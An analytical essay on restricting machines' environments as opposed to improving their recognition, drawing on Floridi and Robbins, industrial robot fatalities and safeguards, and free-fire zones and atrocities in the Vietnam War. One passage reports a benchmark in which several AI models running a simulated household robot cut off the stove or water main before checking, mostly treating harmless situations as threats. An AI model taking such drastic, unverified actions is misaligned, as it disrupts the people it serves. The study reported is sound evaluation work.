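# Restricting the operating environment instead of improving recognition, and the moral hazards of doing so

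## Better recognition or a narrower environment

When a machine cannot reliably tell what is in front of it, its makers can make it safer in two general ways. They can improve its recognition, which is its ability to tell what or who is there and respond accordingly, or they can leave its recognition alone and restrict where, when, on what or among whom it acts. The conditions within which the machine may act are its envelope. Factory owners who put a fence around a robot arm have chosen restriction, and so has the operator of a driverless taxi that runs only in certain districts. Armies face the same choice when soldiers cannot tell fighters from villagers. They can train and equip the soldiers to tell the difference, or order everyone out of an area and treat whoever is left as an enemy. Companies also face this choice when they deploy AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through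 tools, such as running code or sending messages.

An ordinary dishwasher shows how well restriction can work. It cannot tell a plate from a telephone, and it sprays hot water over whatever is inside. This is safe because the box is watertight, the door is shut, and somebody looked at each object before putting it in. A household robot washing dishes at the sink would have to recognise each object itself. Scott Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagines one scrubbing a new nonstick skillet with an abrasive brush, or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate. The dishwasher still depends on recognition, but the person loading it does this before the wash starts.

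### Floridi's enveloping

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extended the word to cover the reshaping of whole environments around machines of limited ability. He argued that people had been doing this for decades without quite noticing. On this account, if driverless vehicles were getting around more easily, it was because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because anyone had built a machine with real intelligence.

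Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, distinguishes the complexity of a task, measured in computing steps and memory, from its difficulty, measured in the skill it takes. Tying a shoelace is simple but difficult, while chess is easy to learn but enormously complex. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so changing the surroundings works when it turns a difficult task into a merely complex one. Nike's self-lacing shoe of 2016, for example, uses a sensor, a motor and a system of cables, so no robot has to tie a lace. Floridi also describes a trade-off: the more sophisticated the machine, the less its environment has to be adapted to it, a process Floridi calls enveloping. An autonomous shuttle is plausible in an airport, which is a controlled place, but less plausible as the school bus in Floridi's village, where there is snow and no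 phone signal.

Floridi strongly doubted in 2019 that the future lay with androids doing chores as people do them, and expected more boxes like the dishwasher. That doubt looks weaker now. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the robotics company Figure shows a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions with no human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the dishes were plastic and the company gave no error rate. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, report that a first batch of 100 household humanoids from the Chinese firm GigaAI has gone into home trials, and that one of the firm's robots loaded a dishwasher in a model apartment. In simulation, the robot model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) closed a fridge in 96% of attempts and loaded a dishwasher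 in 54%. All these robots still put the dishes in one of Floridi's boxes rather than washing them by hand.

Besides handling objects, the machine has to understand the situation. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put six general-purpose AI models in charge of a simulated robot in a house full of networked sensors. The same smoke alarm could mean a pan about to ignite, a pan already on fire, someone cooking, or a broken sensor. The best model fully succeeded on 12 of the 20 tasks. Across all six, the models failed by doing something they should not have done more than twice as often as by leaving out something necessary, and several cut off the stove or the water main before looking at a single image. Most of the failures were false positives, in which a model treated a harmless situation as a threat. Looking first also carries a risk, since in one task the pan catches fire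 170 seconds after the alarm unless the robot has turned off the heat.

The home remains a hard place for a machine to work, for reasons that Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University gives in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). A factory can often arrange for parts to arrive in predictable positions, but a family with children, pets and furniture that gets moved around cannot make its home that predictable without living rather differently.

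That last possibility worried Floridi from the start. In *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2015) compares people and their machines to a married couple. The machine is the spouse who does more and more of the housework but is inflexible and intolerant of mistakes, while the human spouse is adaptable and increasingly lazy. The marriage works because the couple arranges its life around the inflexible spouse. Floridi gives the example of a home with round walls and high-legged furniture, built to suit a robot vacuum cleaner. The example is a joke, but it fairly describes how the burden of adapting to an envelope can fall on the people who live in it.

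### What Robbins wants to know first

Floridi used enveloping to explain why machines succeed. Robbins uses it to decide whether a machine is acceptable at all. The problem he starts from is that nobody can give the reasons for a particular decision by a machine-learning system. His answer is that for many purposes nobody needs to, provided that five other things are known:

- **Training data:** the examples from which the system learned. A skin-cancer detector that learned mostly from fair skin does poorly on darker skin.
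- **Inputs:** everything the sensors and data feeds deliver, taken in combination.
- **Function:** what the machine is for, which also gives testers something to measure it against.
- **Outputs:** everything it can do, wanted or not. A car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs include every swerve.
- **Boundaries:** the range of situations it can meet. A robot vacuum has one floor of a home, which its owner can inspect beforehand. A robot that guided a blind person around a city would have almost no boundaries.

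These items can make up for one another. Robbins argues that if nobody can list a machine's inputs, its outputs must be such that the unknown inputs do not matter. The Go-playing program AlphaGo could receive live video from every street camera in the world and would still produce only a legal move in Go. A machine that fires bullets may be acceptable in a bulletproof room if it fires only when a user tells it to. Driverless cars do not meet this condition, because their inputs are endless and their outputs can kill. Robbins concludes that deploying a machine is unethical where its envelope is too hard to build. Carmakers would reply that they do have an envelope, the operational design domain, which states the roads, weather and speeds they designed the system for.

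One of Robbins's favourable examples is an algorithm that monitors emergency calls and flags voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. At worst, it fails to flag a caller whose heart is failing, which Robbins considers no worse than the same call without the algorithm. That is true only if the call handler listens as carefully as before. If the lack of an alert makes the handler even a little less attentive, the caller is worse off than with no algorithm, and none of the five items would reveal it.

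Robbins also accepts that these requirements rule out general-purpose AI, which by design has no fixed function and no closed list of inputs. In 2019 he described such systems as "not even on the horizon", so little was lost by excluding them. The models that ElMallah and colleagues tested are general-purpose, so the exclusion now covers products that people want to put in homes. Of the items on Robbins's list, only the outputs and the boundaries can still be controlled in these products.

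### Moral hazard, strictly speaking

The inattentive call handler is an instance of moral hazard in the economist's sense, which is narrower than the common use of the phrase for any moral danger. Braynen (2013), in *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards*, describes it as the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the consequences if things go badly. Insurance is the standard example, since a policyholder who expects full reimbursement and no rise in premiums has little financial reason to be careful. Economists generally regard this as a rational response to incentives and attach no blame to it, but Braynen argues that moral hazards are not morally neutral.

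Driving families from their homes to create an exclusion zone is a moral hazard in the loose sense of a moral danger, whatever happens afterwards. Moral hazard in the strict sense arises only if those who run the zone take less care because others bear the consequences of mistakes. A rough test is whether they would act differently if they bore those consequences themselves. A risk shift, which transfers danger, cost or blame onto people in or near the zone, makes moral hazard possible, but it can be unfair even if nobody takes less care. An insurer agrees to carry a risk, charges for it, and can insist on smoke detectors, whereas someone who lives beside an exclusion zone usually had no chance to do any of these things.

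Restricting the environment can create two moral hazards. The immediate one is that operators take less care inside the zone, because checking seems like wasted effort if everything there is supposed to be a legitimate target, or at least nothing that matters. The slower one is that there is less reason to improve recognition. A mistake inside the zone may never be recorded as one, because anyone hurt there is presumed not to have been harmless. Without a count of errors, there is no pressure to reduce them and no data to help do so.

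### Three assumptions

Restriction rests on three assumptions. The dishwasher satisfies all of them so easily that it is a slightly misleading model for anything bigger.

1. **The dangerous mistakes cannot arise inside.** Small mistakes may. A dishwasher will ruin a wooden spoon. But the mistake that people fear must have nobody to happen to.

2. **People know where the boundary is, and something enforces it.** The dishwasher's door does both jobs; a line on a map does neither. Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, have a form of words for this. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an "envelope-constrained" claim holds that a system is safe only while it operates within validated limits, and it must come with a mechanism that detects departures and then halts the system, degrades it or hands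 over to a human. A limit that nobody monitors would not support the claim.

3. **People can stay out at a cost they can bear.** Nobody gives up anything by staying out of a dishwasher. Robbins's fully enveloped road is different, since it would have no pedestrians, no cyclists and no human drivers, and people who could not afford a driverless car would be left with whatever crumbling roads remained.

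Engineers tend to give the third assumption the least attention, but the first depends on it. If staying out means losing a harvest or leaving a sick parent behind, some people will stay and others will come back, and the dangerous mistake can then happen inside the area. These people will be there whether or not a warning makes them responsible for what happens to them, which is a separate moral question.

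### An invented example

In an invented example, an area holds 900 civilians and 100 fighters. A force moving through the area tries to tell them apart and wrongly engages 2% of the civilians. It harms everyone it engages. Alternatively, the force could clear the area until only 20 civilians remain, and then either fire at everyone or keep trying to tell people apart.

| Policy | Civilians present | Share wrongly engaged | Civilians harmed |
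|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, no clearance | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Clearance, then fire at everyone | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Clearance and recognition | 20 | 2% | 0.4 on average |

Let C be the number of civilians at the start, R the number who remain after clearance, and e the error rate of recognition. Recognition alone harms e × C civilians, and a zone without recognition harms R. The zone therefore does better only if R/C < e, meaning that the share of civilians who remain is smaller than the error rate. In this case the break-even point is 18 people. The force moved 880 of 900 civilians, which left 20, so it did slightly worse than if it had left everyone in place and relied on recognition.

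This share is measured against the original 900 civilians. It differs from the proportion of civilians among the people still in the area, which is one in six if all 100 fighters stay. The rule also quantifies Floridi's trade-off. If recognition is wrong about 10% of civilians, the zone breaks even with 90 of them left inside, but if recognition is wrong about only 0.5%, at most four can remain for the zone to do as well.

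Combining clearance with recognition harms fewer civilians than either alternative for any error rate below 100%. So, as far as harm to civilians goes, clearing an area is never a reason to stop looking. A force that stops must have other reasons, such as that looking takes time, exposes soldiers to fire, and lets some fighters escape. The example leaves out these drawbacks, but a commander cannot ignore them. Because the force bears these drawbacks but not the harm to the 20 civilians, an economist would expect moral hazard.

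Soldiers can also become less careful without deciding to. Suppose clearing an area reduces the number of civilians from 900 to 20, but soldiers who believe it is empty become careless and their error rate rises from 2% to 50%. They then harm 10 civilians on average, which is still fewer than the 18 they would have harmed before the clearance. If 200 civilians remain, however, an error rate of 9% is enough to cancel the benefit. Clearing the area also weakens the incentive to improve recognition. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% spares nine people on average when 900 are present, but only 0.2 when 20 are. Some of that loss of interest is sensible because there is less to gain, but not if nobody has checked the count and 200 civilians are actually present.

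The example's largest omission is what happens to the 880 people who left. Clearance spared each of them a 2% chance of wrongful attack, or 17.6 expected casualties in all. If moving does comparable harm to 2% of them, for example through exposure or the loss of medical care, it cancels that gain even for a force that keeps its recognition. Lost homes and livelihoods add to the harm. The example also assumes that those who remain are like the people who left, when they may well be those least able to move. Finally, it only adds up casualties, but the law of war forbids attacks on civilians as such, and a force does not meet its duty of distinction by firing at everyone in a thinly populated place.

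Finally, the example stipulates that 20 civilians remain. A real force would have to find that out by telling civilians from fighters across the whole area, which is the task it was trying to avoid.

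## Industrial robots behind fences

Finding out who remains in a cleared area is hard for an army but fairly easy for a factory with a caged robot, because people enter the cage through a gate, and a switch on the gate can stop the robot. The fenced robot is therefore arguably the fairest use of restriction among large machines. The robot usually recognises nothing and repeats a programmed path whether or not somebody is standing in it.

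### How a guarded cell works

OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the US workplace safety regulator's manual for inspectors, describes the usual arrangement. A fence around the robot forms a cell that keeps people out of the arm's reach. The gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Where a solid fence would get in the way of the work, a light curtain (a row of light beams) or a pressure-sensitive mat can stop the robot when someone enters. Emergency-stop buttons back up the interlock, but they help only if somebody notices the trouble and can reach one.

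Anyone entering the cell to do repairs should lock out the robot as well as open the gate. Lockout means cutting off the electricity, compressed air and hydraulic pressure and locking the switches in the off position, normally with a padlock whose key the worker keeps. Without the padlock, a colleague could shut the gate and start the robot while the worker is still inside, because the interlock only detects whether the gate is closed.

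Programmers are an exception, since they often have to stand beside a live robot and lead it through its movements with a hand-held control called a teach pendant. In this mode the robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. The programmer also holds an enabling switch, which typically has three positions and permits motion only in the middle one. It is designed to stop the robot if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

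### Verified and presumed emptiness

In a properly guarded cell, the interlock, the restart procedure and the padlock together ensure that the robot runs only after a person or device has verified that nobody is inside. A cell is only presumed empty if the factory relies on a rule, a sign or a training course to keep people out, and the robot would run even with someone inside. A person who breaks the rule may be killed in a cell that is presumed empty, whereas in a verified one they would only stop the machine.

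The early deaths all happened in spaces that were presumed to be empty. Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, was the first person known to have died in a robot accident. In January 1979, he entered the third level of a robotic storage area to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*. His family said the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*.

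Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died in July 1981 while checking a faulty robot. He had jumped over a barrier that would have cut the power if he had opened it. He then apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. His colleagues did not know how to stop it. The plant later put man-high fences around its two other robots.

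The clearest example is a death at an American die-casting plant in July 1984, which NIOSH, the government's workplace safety research institute, investigated. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot had a safety rail with an interlocked gate, but there were gaps of 32 inches between the gate and the casting machine and 19 inches at the far end of the rail. The operator either walked through a gap or climbed the rail, probably to clean up scrap metal with an air gun. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, stalled, and went on pressing. A man at the next work station could not see him and heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look.

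The interlock guarded only one way in, and the company relied on a rule to keep workers from using the others. NIOSH concluded that the major factor may have been the victim's own behaviour. He had finished a week-long robot course three weeks earlier, and colleagues had warned him about going in. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that many people at the plant considered him one of the most adept with its robots. Yet colleagues had also seen him inside before with the robot running, so the rule had already failed. After his death, the employer fenced the gaps, which made unauthorised entry impossible. That change seems to me a better guide to the cause than NIOSH's conclusion about his behaviour. NIOSH's alert later that year, *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), recommended backing up interlocked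 gates with sensors that stop the robot whenever a worker crosses the barrier.

### Who still goes inside

A fence keeps out nearly everyone in a factory and barely inconveniences them, which is the third assumption behind restriction. But programmers, repairers, and whoever has to clear a jam must go inside to do their jobs. In its guidelines, OSHA (1987) observed that robots had created a new type of employee, the corrective maintenance worker.

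Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, gives the best count of the deaths. The data come from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and official records. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "laser guided", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. This produced 41 deaths in 26 years:

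| Circumstance | Deaths out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Stationary robot | 34 |
| Robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim | 32 |
| Maintenance under way | 24 |
| Description mentions a robot cell, cage or light curtain | 10 |

Descriptions of 17 of the 24 maintenance deaths gave the type of work, which in 12 cases was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These interruptions are short, so a full lockout can seem like more trouble than the job itself. A high share of deaths during maintenance is also roughly what one would expect if fences were protecting everyone else.

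The count is probably too low, because the search would miss any death whose description used none of the search words. EHS Today reported an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths for the shorter period 1992 to 2015, and the difference may be partly due to what counts as a robot. The maintenance and cage figures are also minimums, because many descriptions left out such details, so some of the other 31 robots may also have had fences. Deaths stayed at roughly seven to nine in each five- or six-year period while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. That suggests the risk per robot fell, but Layne could not calculate a death rate without knowing how many Americans worked near robots.

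*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and typically caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet. South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. The two countries' totals are not comparable because the US total includes only severe injuries.

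These counts are patchy, but they exist because everybody agrees that a worker's death in a robot cell is an error. Nobody presumes that it was acceptable for the robot to hit whoever was inside. The moral hazard of unrecorded mistakes is therefore much weaker here.

### Taking the fence away

Fences take up floor space and prevent people and robots from working on the same part. In February 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that under the revised standard a "robot cell" must protect people but can do so with scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence. The new edition requires more than 20 such functions, where the old one required only a few. It also includes a formerly separate specification for collaborative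 robots, which share a workspace with people.

One of the two main techniques for protecting people near robots is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors detect a person approaching and the robot slows, then stops before the person can reach it. Suppose a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the worker at 2 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds of steady braking to stop the arm. In that half second the worker covers 0.8 metres and the arm 0.6, so the sensor has to detect the worker at least 1.4 metres away, plus a margin for measurement error and an outstretched hand. If the arm slows when the worker enters an outer zone, the inner stopping zone can be smaller.

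The alternative is power and force limiting, which allows the robot to touch people but not hard enough to injure them. Some robots are too light and slow to do harm, while others have joint sensors that detect contact and stop the arm. OSHA distinguishes a bump, after which the person can move away, from contact that traps a hand or chest against something fixed. The man in 1984 was trapped, and the robot's stalling did not free him. The installer has to work out which parts of the body the robot could hit or trap, and measure the force and pressure against a limit for each. The robot must not touch the face, temples or throat at all. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the revised standard adds a test for the maximum force of one class of robot. The tool also matters, because a blade can injure someone even when the arm's force is limited.

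Sensing has returned, then, but only to detect that a body is near or that the robot has touched something. The robot does not have to identify the person or infer their intentions. Because missing a person could be fatal, while mistaking a trolley for one only halts production for a few seconds, designers can set the sensors to stop the robot for almost anything. This works because a robot arm can nearly always stop safely, unless it has already trapped someone.

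### Who bears the remaining risk

Few people are near an industrial robot, and their employer knows who they are, can train them, pays them to be there, and in most rich countries must insure them against injury. The standard is designed around these conditions, so a factory cannot meet it by putting up a fence and warning the neighbours. ISO (2025) states that the part on robot cells does not cover hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access.

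A jury awarded Williams's estate $10 million against Litton, which had made the storage system, and Litton settled for less. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989). Workers' compensation law gives injured employees benefits without proof of fault, and in exchange it generally shields the employer from lawsuits. Ford had not expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses, so it owed Litton nothing, even if it had broken its promise about the lockout. An employer in that position controls who enters the cell but does not bear the full cost of a death there, which leaves some room for moral hazard in the strict sense.

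In June 2016, Regina Elsea, aged 20, entered a robot cell at the car-parts maker Ajin in Alabama to deal with a sensor fault. A machine started up and a robotic arm struck her, and she died of her injuries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the company had written lockout procedures but had known for at least two years that supervisors were not enforcing them effectively. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of supervisors, who did nothing. Supervisors did so themselves twice. Ajin pleaded guilty and had to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020) describes Elsea as a temporary worker. Temporary staff are likely to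 find it harder than permanent staff to insist on a procedure that their supervisors ignore.

Outside contractors face a related problem because they may not know how a particular cell behaves. In one accident that OSHA describes, a service company's worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor detected only whether its beam was unbroken, so once the reflector was clean, it sent the signal to resume with the worker still in the cell, and the robot struck the worker.

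Bypassing guards is common well beyond robots. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, about machines of all kinds. On average, respondents estimated that safeguards were out of action at least some of the time on 27% of machines, and permanently on 10%. The respondents were volunteers and the figures were not checked by inspection. Most thought the problem had shrunk over the previous decade. People most often bypassed safeguards while clearing faults. Just over half of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypass. The average estimate was 33% of machines where superiors tolerated the practice and 23% where they did not. A permanent bypass is more dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know about it, and may presume a robot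 cell is empty when the safeguard no longer verifies that it is.

Movable guards such as interlocked gates fared worst. About 45% of respondents said that people bypassed them frequently or permanently, compared with 15% for light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less. Replacing a gate with a good sensor may therefore remove the temptation to bypass it. The insurers have a financial interest in removing that temptation because they pay for the injuries. Under the rule in DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, a machine that gives people a strong incentive to bypass its guards counts as unsafe, and the company must not run it.

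## Free-fire zones in the Vietnam War

In South Vietnam, American troops fought guerrillas, known as the Viet Cong or VC, who lived among farmers and wore the same black cotton clothes. Simons, who reported on the war, recalls in *Free Fire Zones* that the troops seldom knew for certain which villages were on their side. Some villages sheltered the guerrillas willingly, others did so because armed men had moved in, and many were firmly anti-communist.

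Unless they were clearly defending themselves, the Americans also needed permission from South Vietnamese officials, usually the province or district chief, to fire on most targets. Guerrillas could slip away while the Americans waited. A free-fire zone was an area where the officials had given that permission in advance.

The slow procedure of asking permission was useful because local officials were supposed to know who lived where. Directive 525-3, which the US command in Vietnam (MACV) issued in October 1966, told commanders to ask these officials where friendly people were. It also recommended taking along Vietnamese liaison officers, who could help tell friend from foe. The Department of the Army (1970) collected the directive for its inquiry into the My Lai massacre. Asking permission meant that somebody who might recognise each target considered it first, and a free-fire zone removed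 that check along with the delay.

### What the designation allowed

The Peers Report, from the Army's My Lai inquiry, defines a free-fire zone as a marked-out area, "usually free of any known populace", that officials had approved in advance for all kinds of fire (reprinted in Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976, *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up*). According to the report, MACV replaced the term in 1967 with "specified strike zone", meaning an area where a province chief allowed strikes without further political clearance. However, the new term already appeared in Directive 525-3 in 1966, and soldiers kept using "free-fire zone" after the change.

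MACV's artillery directive of January 1968 shows what difference the designation made:

| Target area | What gunners needed |
|---|---|
| Specified strike zone | No further approval and no observer, for any target |
| Uninhabited area outside a zone | Local approval, unless the target was an enemy force in contact or an observer had clearly identified it as hostile |
| Village occupied by noncombatants | An observer and local approval, normally after a warning |

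On paper, the law of war still applied everywhere, including in free-fire zones. Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone* (2013), on a website about the war, defends the zones by arguing that they lifted a political requirement peculiar to Vietnam and that the Geneva and Hague rules still bound commanders inside them.

That account is right about the law, but it understates what the zones changed. Unobserved fire means shelling a place while nobody watches what the shells hit. This endangers any civilians who are there, so even the official version depended on the zone being empty. A factory's interlock checks a robot cell every time the gate opens, but a province chief approved a zone once, and the approval remained in force even if a family walked back the next week.

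Directive 525-3 told planners to leave out populated areas "except those in accepted VC bases", so some zones were expected to contain people. Porter points out in *My Lai Probe Hid Policy That Led to Massacre* that the Peers Report omitted this exception when it summarised the instruction. Porter concludes that official policy left civilians in long-held communist areas open to indiscriminate violence.

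The directives do not quite go that far. The artillery rule for villages made no exception for those inside a zone, so a strict reader could still have insisted on an observer and a district chief's approval. Another directive, on property, warned that people living under VC control were not necessarily hostile and might not have chosen it. But an officer would have had to read three documents together to work this out. Porter quotes the memoir of General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, as holding that once the zones existed, "anybody who remained had to be considered an enemy combatant", a presumption the doctrine was supposed to exclude.

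### Emptying the Song Ve Valley

The Song Ve Valley, in Quang Ngai province, was four miles wide and six miles long, and about 5,000 people lived there. In the summer of 1967 the Army set out to move them to refugee centres, both to protect them from crossfire and to stop them from growing rice that could feed the enemy. *Rogue GIs unleashed wave of terror in Central Highlands* (2003), the first article in an investigation by the Toledo newspaper The Blade, describes what happened.

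Helicopters dropped leaflets ordering everyone out of the valley. When many people stayed, soldiers burned villages and rounded up the inhabitants by day. At night, enemy fighters in the mountains threw grenades at the soldiers' camps. The valley then became a free-fire zone, and troops fired on people they found in it. Days later, aircraft sprayed thousands of gallons of defoliant so that nobody could grow rice.

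Directive 525-3 called for warnings by leaflet and broadcast "whenever possible", with due regard to security and the success of the mission. It also provided for shifting the blame for military action onto the Viet Cong. Simons reports that some peasants could not read the leaflets and that hurried evacuations left large numbers of people behind.

Others understood but stayed because this was ancestral land, where their families had farmed for generations and buried their dead. Lu Thuan, a farmer, told The Blade that the villagers took no side in the war and wanted to stay on their land. The camps gave them little reason to leave. Concrete walls and barbed wire surrounded the camps, which the US State Department criticised in 1967 for lacking food and shelter. Some people fled only as far as another hamlet, and some hid. By all accounts, a group of elderly farmers thought they were safe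 because they were too old to be soldiers.

Charlie Company lists three options for a villager: stay near the fields and risk living in a free-fire zone, join the VC and become a target, or become a refugee. The choice was hardest for those least able to move. The people soldiers shot in the valley included two partially blind men they had found wandering there, whom leaflets would not have helped.

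Clearances elsewhere were on a similar scale. In January 1967, Operation Cedar Falls removed about 6,000 villagers from the Iron Triangle, a Viet Cong stronghold northwest of Saigon. These figures cover only the people troops moved, and nobody appears to have counted those who stayed or came back. By the break-even rule, if a force would have mistaken 2% of Song Ve's 5,000 villagers for enemies, firing at everyone would have done less harm only if fewer than 100 remained.

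### The Tiger Force evidence

The soldiers in the valley included Tiger Force, a reconnaissance platoon of 45 paratroopers from the 101st Airborne Division. Between May and November 1967, its members killed unarmed villagers and prisoners across two provinces. The Army investigated from 1971 to 1975 and interviewed 137 witnesses. It concluded that 18 soldiers had committed crimes, including murder and assault, but charged nobody.

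The Blade spent eight months investigating the case, using the Army's records and radio logs and more than 100 interviews with former soldiers and Vietnamese civilians. The records show that the platoon shot or stabbed to death at least 81 people. The newspaper's larger estimate, of several hundred, is based on memories more than three decades old. For example, The Blade's *Elite unit savaged civilians in Vietnam* (2003) cites a medic who recalled counting 120 unarmed villagers killed in one month. The total will probably remain uncertain because some records are missing and several witnesses had died. Individual killings are better established because several soldiers often described the same one under oath within a few years of the war.

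According to The Blade, 19 of the 30 allegations that the Army investigated concerned free-fire zones. That does not prove the zones caused the killings. Nobody knows what share of its time the platoon spent inside them, and it had begun executing prisoners in May, before it reached the valley. An ambush that month had also killed two of its men and wounded 25. Some of the platoon's members might have killed civilians even if there had been no free-fire zones.

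At least eight officers with authority over the platoon provided more direct evidence of what the soldiers believed when they swore that a free-fire zone gave the men the right to "kill anything that moved". Officers under investigation had an obvious motive to say that the rules permitted what had happened. But Westmoreland was not a suspect in that inquiry when he wrote much the same in his memoir, and Douglas Teeters, a former private, described the attitude to the newspaper just as plainly: "If they were civilians, what can you do? They shouldn't have been out there."

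On 28 July 1967, the platoon opened fire on ten elderly farmers in a rice paddy and killed four. One soldier later recalled that the men had known the farmers were unarmed "but we shot them anyway". The soldiers had let a presumption about the area override what they knew, so better binoculars or more interpreters would not have saved the farmers.

In other places, troops made villagers look hostile. A sergeant's letter about the 9th Infantry Division, excerpted in Type Investigations (2008), describes a policy of shooting anyone who ran. Helicopters would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran, and then the crew shot him. Running was a nearly worthless test for guerrillas, since an innocent farmer had every reason to run. The sergeant wrote that the unit excused its attacks on villages by saying the villages were in free-fire zones.

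### How the body count hid the errors

The US military wanted to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. It tracked its progress by counting the enemy dead, and Guernica's *Anything That Moves* describes this body count as the military's scorecard. Eleven former officers said under oath in the Tiger Force inquiry that their superiors measured success by the number killed rather than by whether troops took a village.

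Suppose one patrol kills ten guerrillas and no civilians, while another kills ten guerrillas and ten civilians. If both report everyone they killed as Viet Cong, the second patrol appears to have done twice as well, because its ten mistakes are counted as successes.

Five former soldiers told The Blade that Tiger Force's leaders did this to cover up shootings. The Army's logs support their account. Over ten days in November 1967, the platoon claimed to have killed 49 Viet Cong but found no weapons on 46 of them. Rion Causey, a former medic, remembered reports that Viet Cong had been shot running from a hut, when the people shot had not been running and nobody knew whether they were Viet Cong.

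The same pattern appeared on a much larger scale in the Mekong Delta. In one week of April 1969, during Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division counted 699 enemy dead, captured nine weapons and lost one American, according to Nick Turse's history of the war, as quoted in ZNetwork's *Review of ‘Kill Anything That Moves’*. An American official estimated that the whole operation killed up to 5,000 noncombatants, and an internal Army investigation treated that estimate as low. The Army said publicly that many of the dead had been unarmed guerrillas.

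This explanation has some basis. Guerrillas had porters and lookouts who might be unarmed, and survivors could carry off a dead man's rifle, so a missing weapon does not prove that the dead person was a civilian. But 78 bodies for every captured weapon should have prompted somebody to check, and the theory of the unarmed guerrilla made checking seem unnecessary. Historians also dispute Turse's broader claim that atrocities were pervasive in every unit and period of the war, so one division's figures should not be taken as representative of every division.

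MACV required units to report without delay if they injured or killed noncombatants, and anyone who learned of a possible war crime had to tell a commander. Directive 525-3 also told commanders to work with the province chief to compensate civilians promptly. These duties began only once somebody accepted that the victim was a civilian. When a patrol reported a farmer as a dead guerrilla, there was no accident to investigate, and presumably no payment to the farmer's family.

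At My Lai in March 1968, where troops killed at least 175 people and perhaps more than 400, the task force's headquarters recorded 84 VC dead at one location. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, then found a ditch 300 metres away that his crew estimated held 50 to 100 bodies. According to the Peers Report in Goldstein and colleagues, Thompson told his commanding officer that morning about the needless killing of women, children and older men. Thompson's account lost much of its content as it went up the chain of command. When it reached the division's commanding general, the general was mainly concerned that troops had fired more than they needed to and that Thompson had quarrelled with an officer on the ground.

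The errors also distorted estimates for the whole war. The political scientist Guenter Lewy, who was broadly sympathetic to the American side, started from an official total of about 950,000 enemy dead between 1965 and 1974. He reduced it by 30% because Defense Department officials thought the counts were inflated, then assumed that a third of the remaining 666,000 were civilians, which gives about 222,000. The result depends heavily on that assumed share. A quarter would give about 166,000 and a half about 333,000. These figures cover the entire war, not just free-fire zones.

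One Defense Department analyst put civilian deaths at 195,000. That estimate relied largely on hospital data and left out civilians whom US forces had killed and reported as enemies. In 1975, a Senate subcommittee on refugees estimated 415,000 civilian deaths. The two figures differ partly because of how soldiers had labelled the dead.

### Warnings and doubt in the law of war

The Geneva Conventions of 1949, the older Hague rules and customary law all bound American forces in Vietnam. The clearest statement of the rules that make it wrong to treat everyone in a zone as hostile is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which states adopted in 1977. The Protocol does not apply retrospectively, and the United States never joined it.

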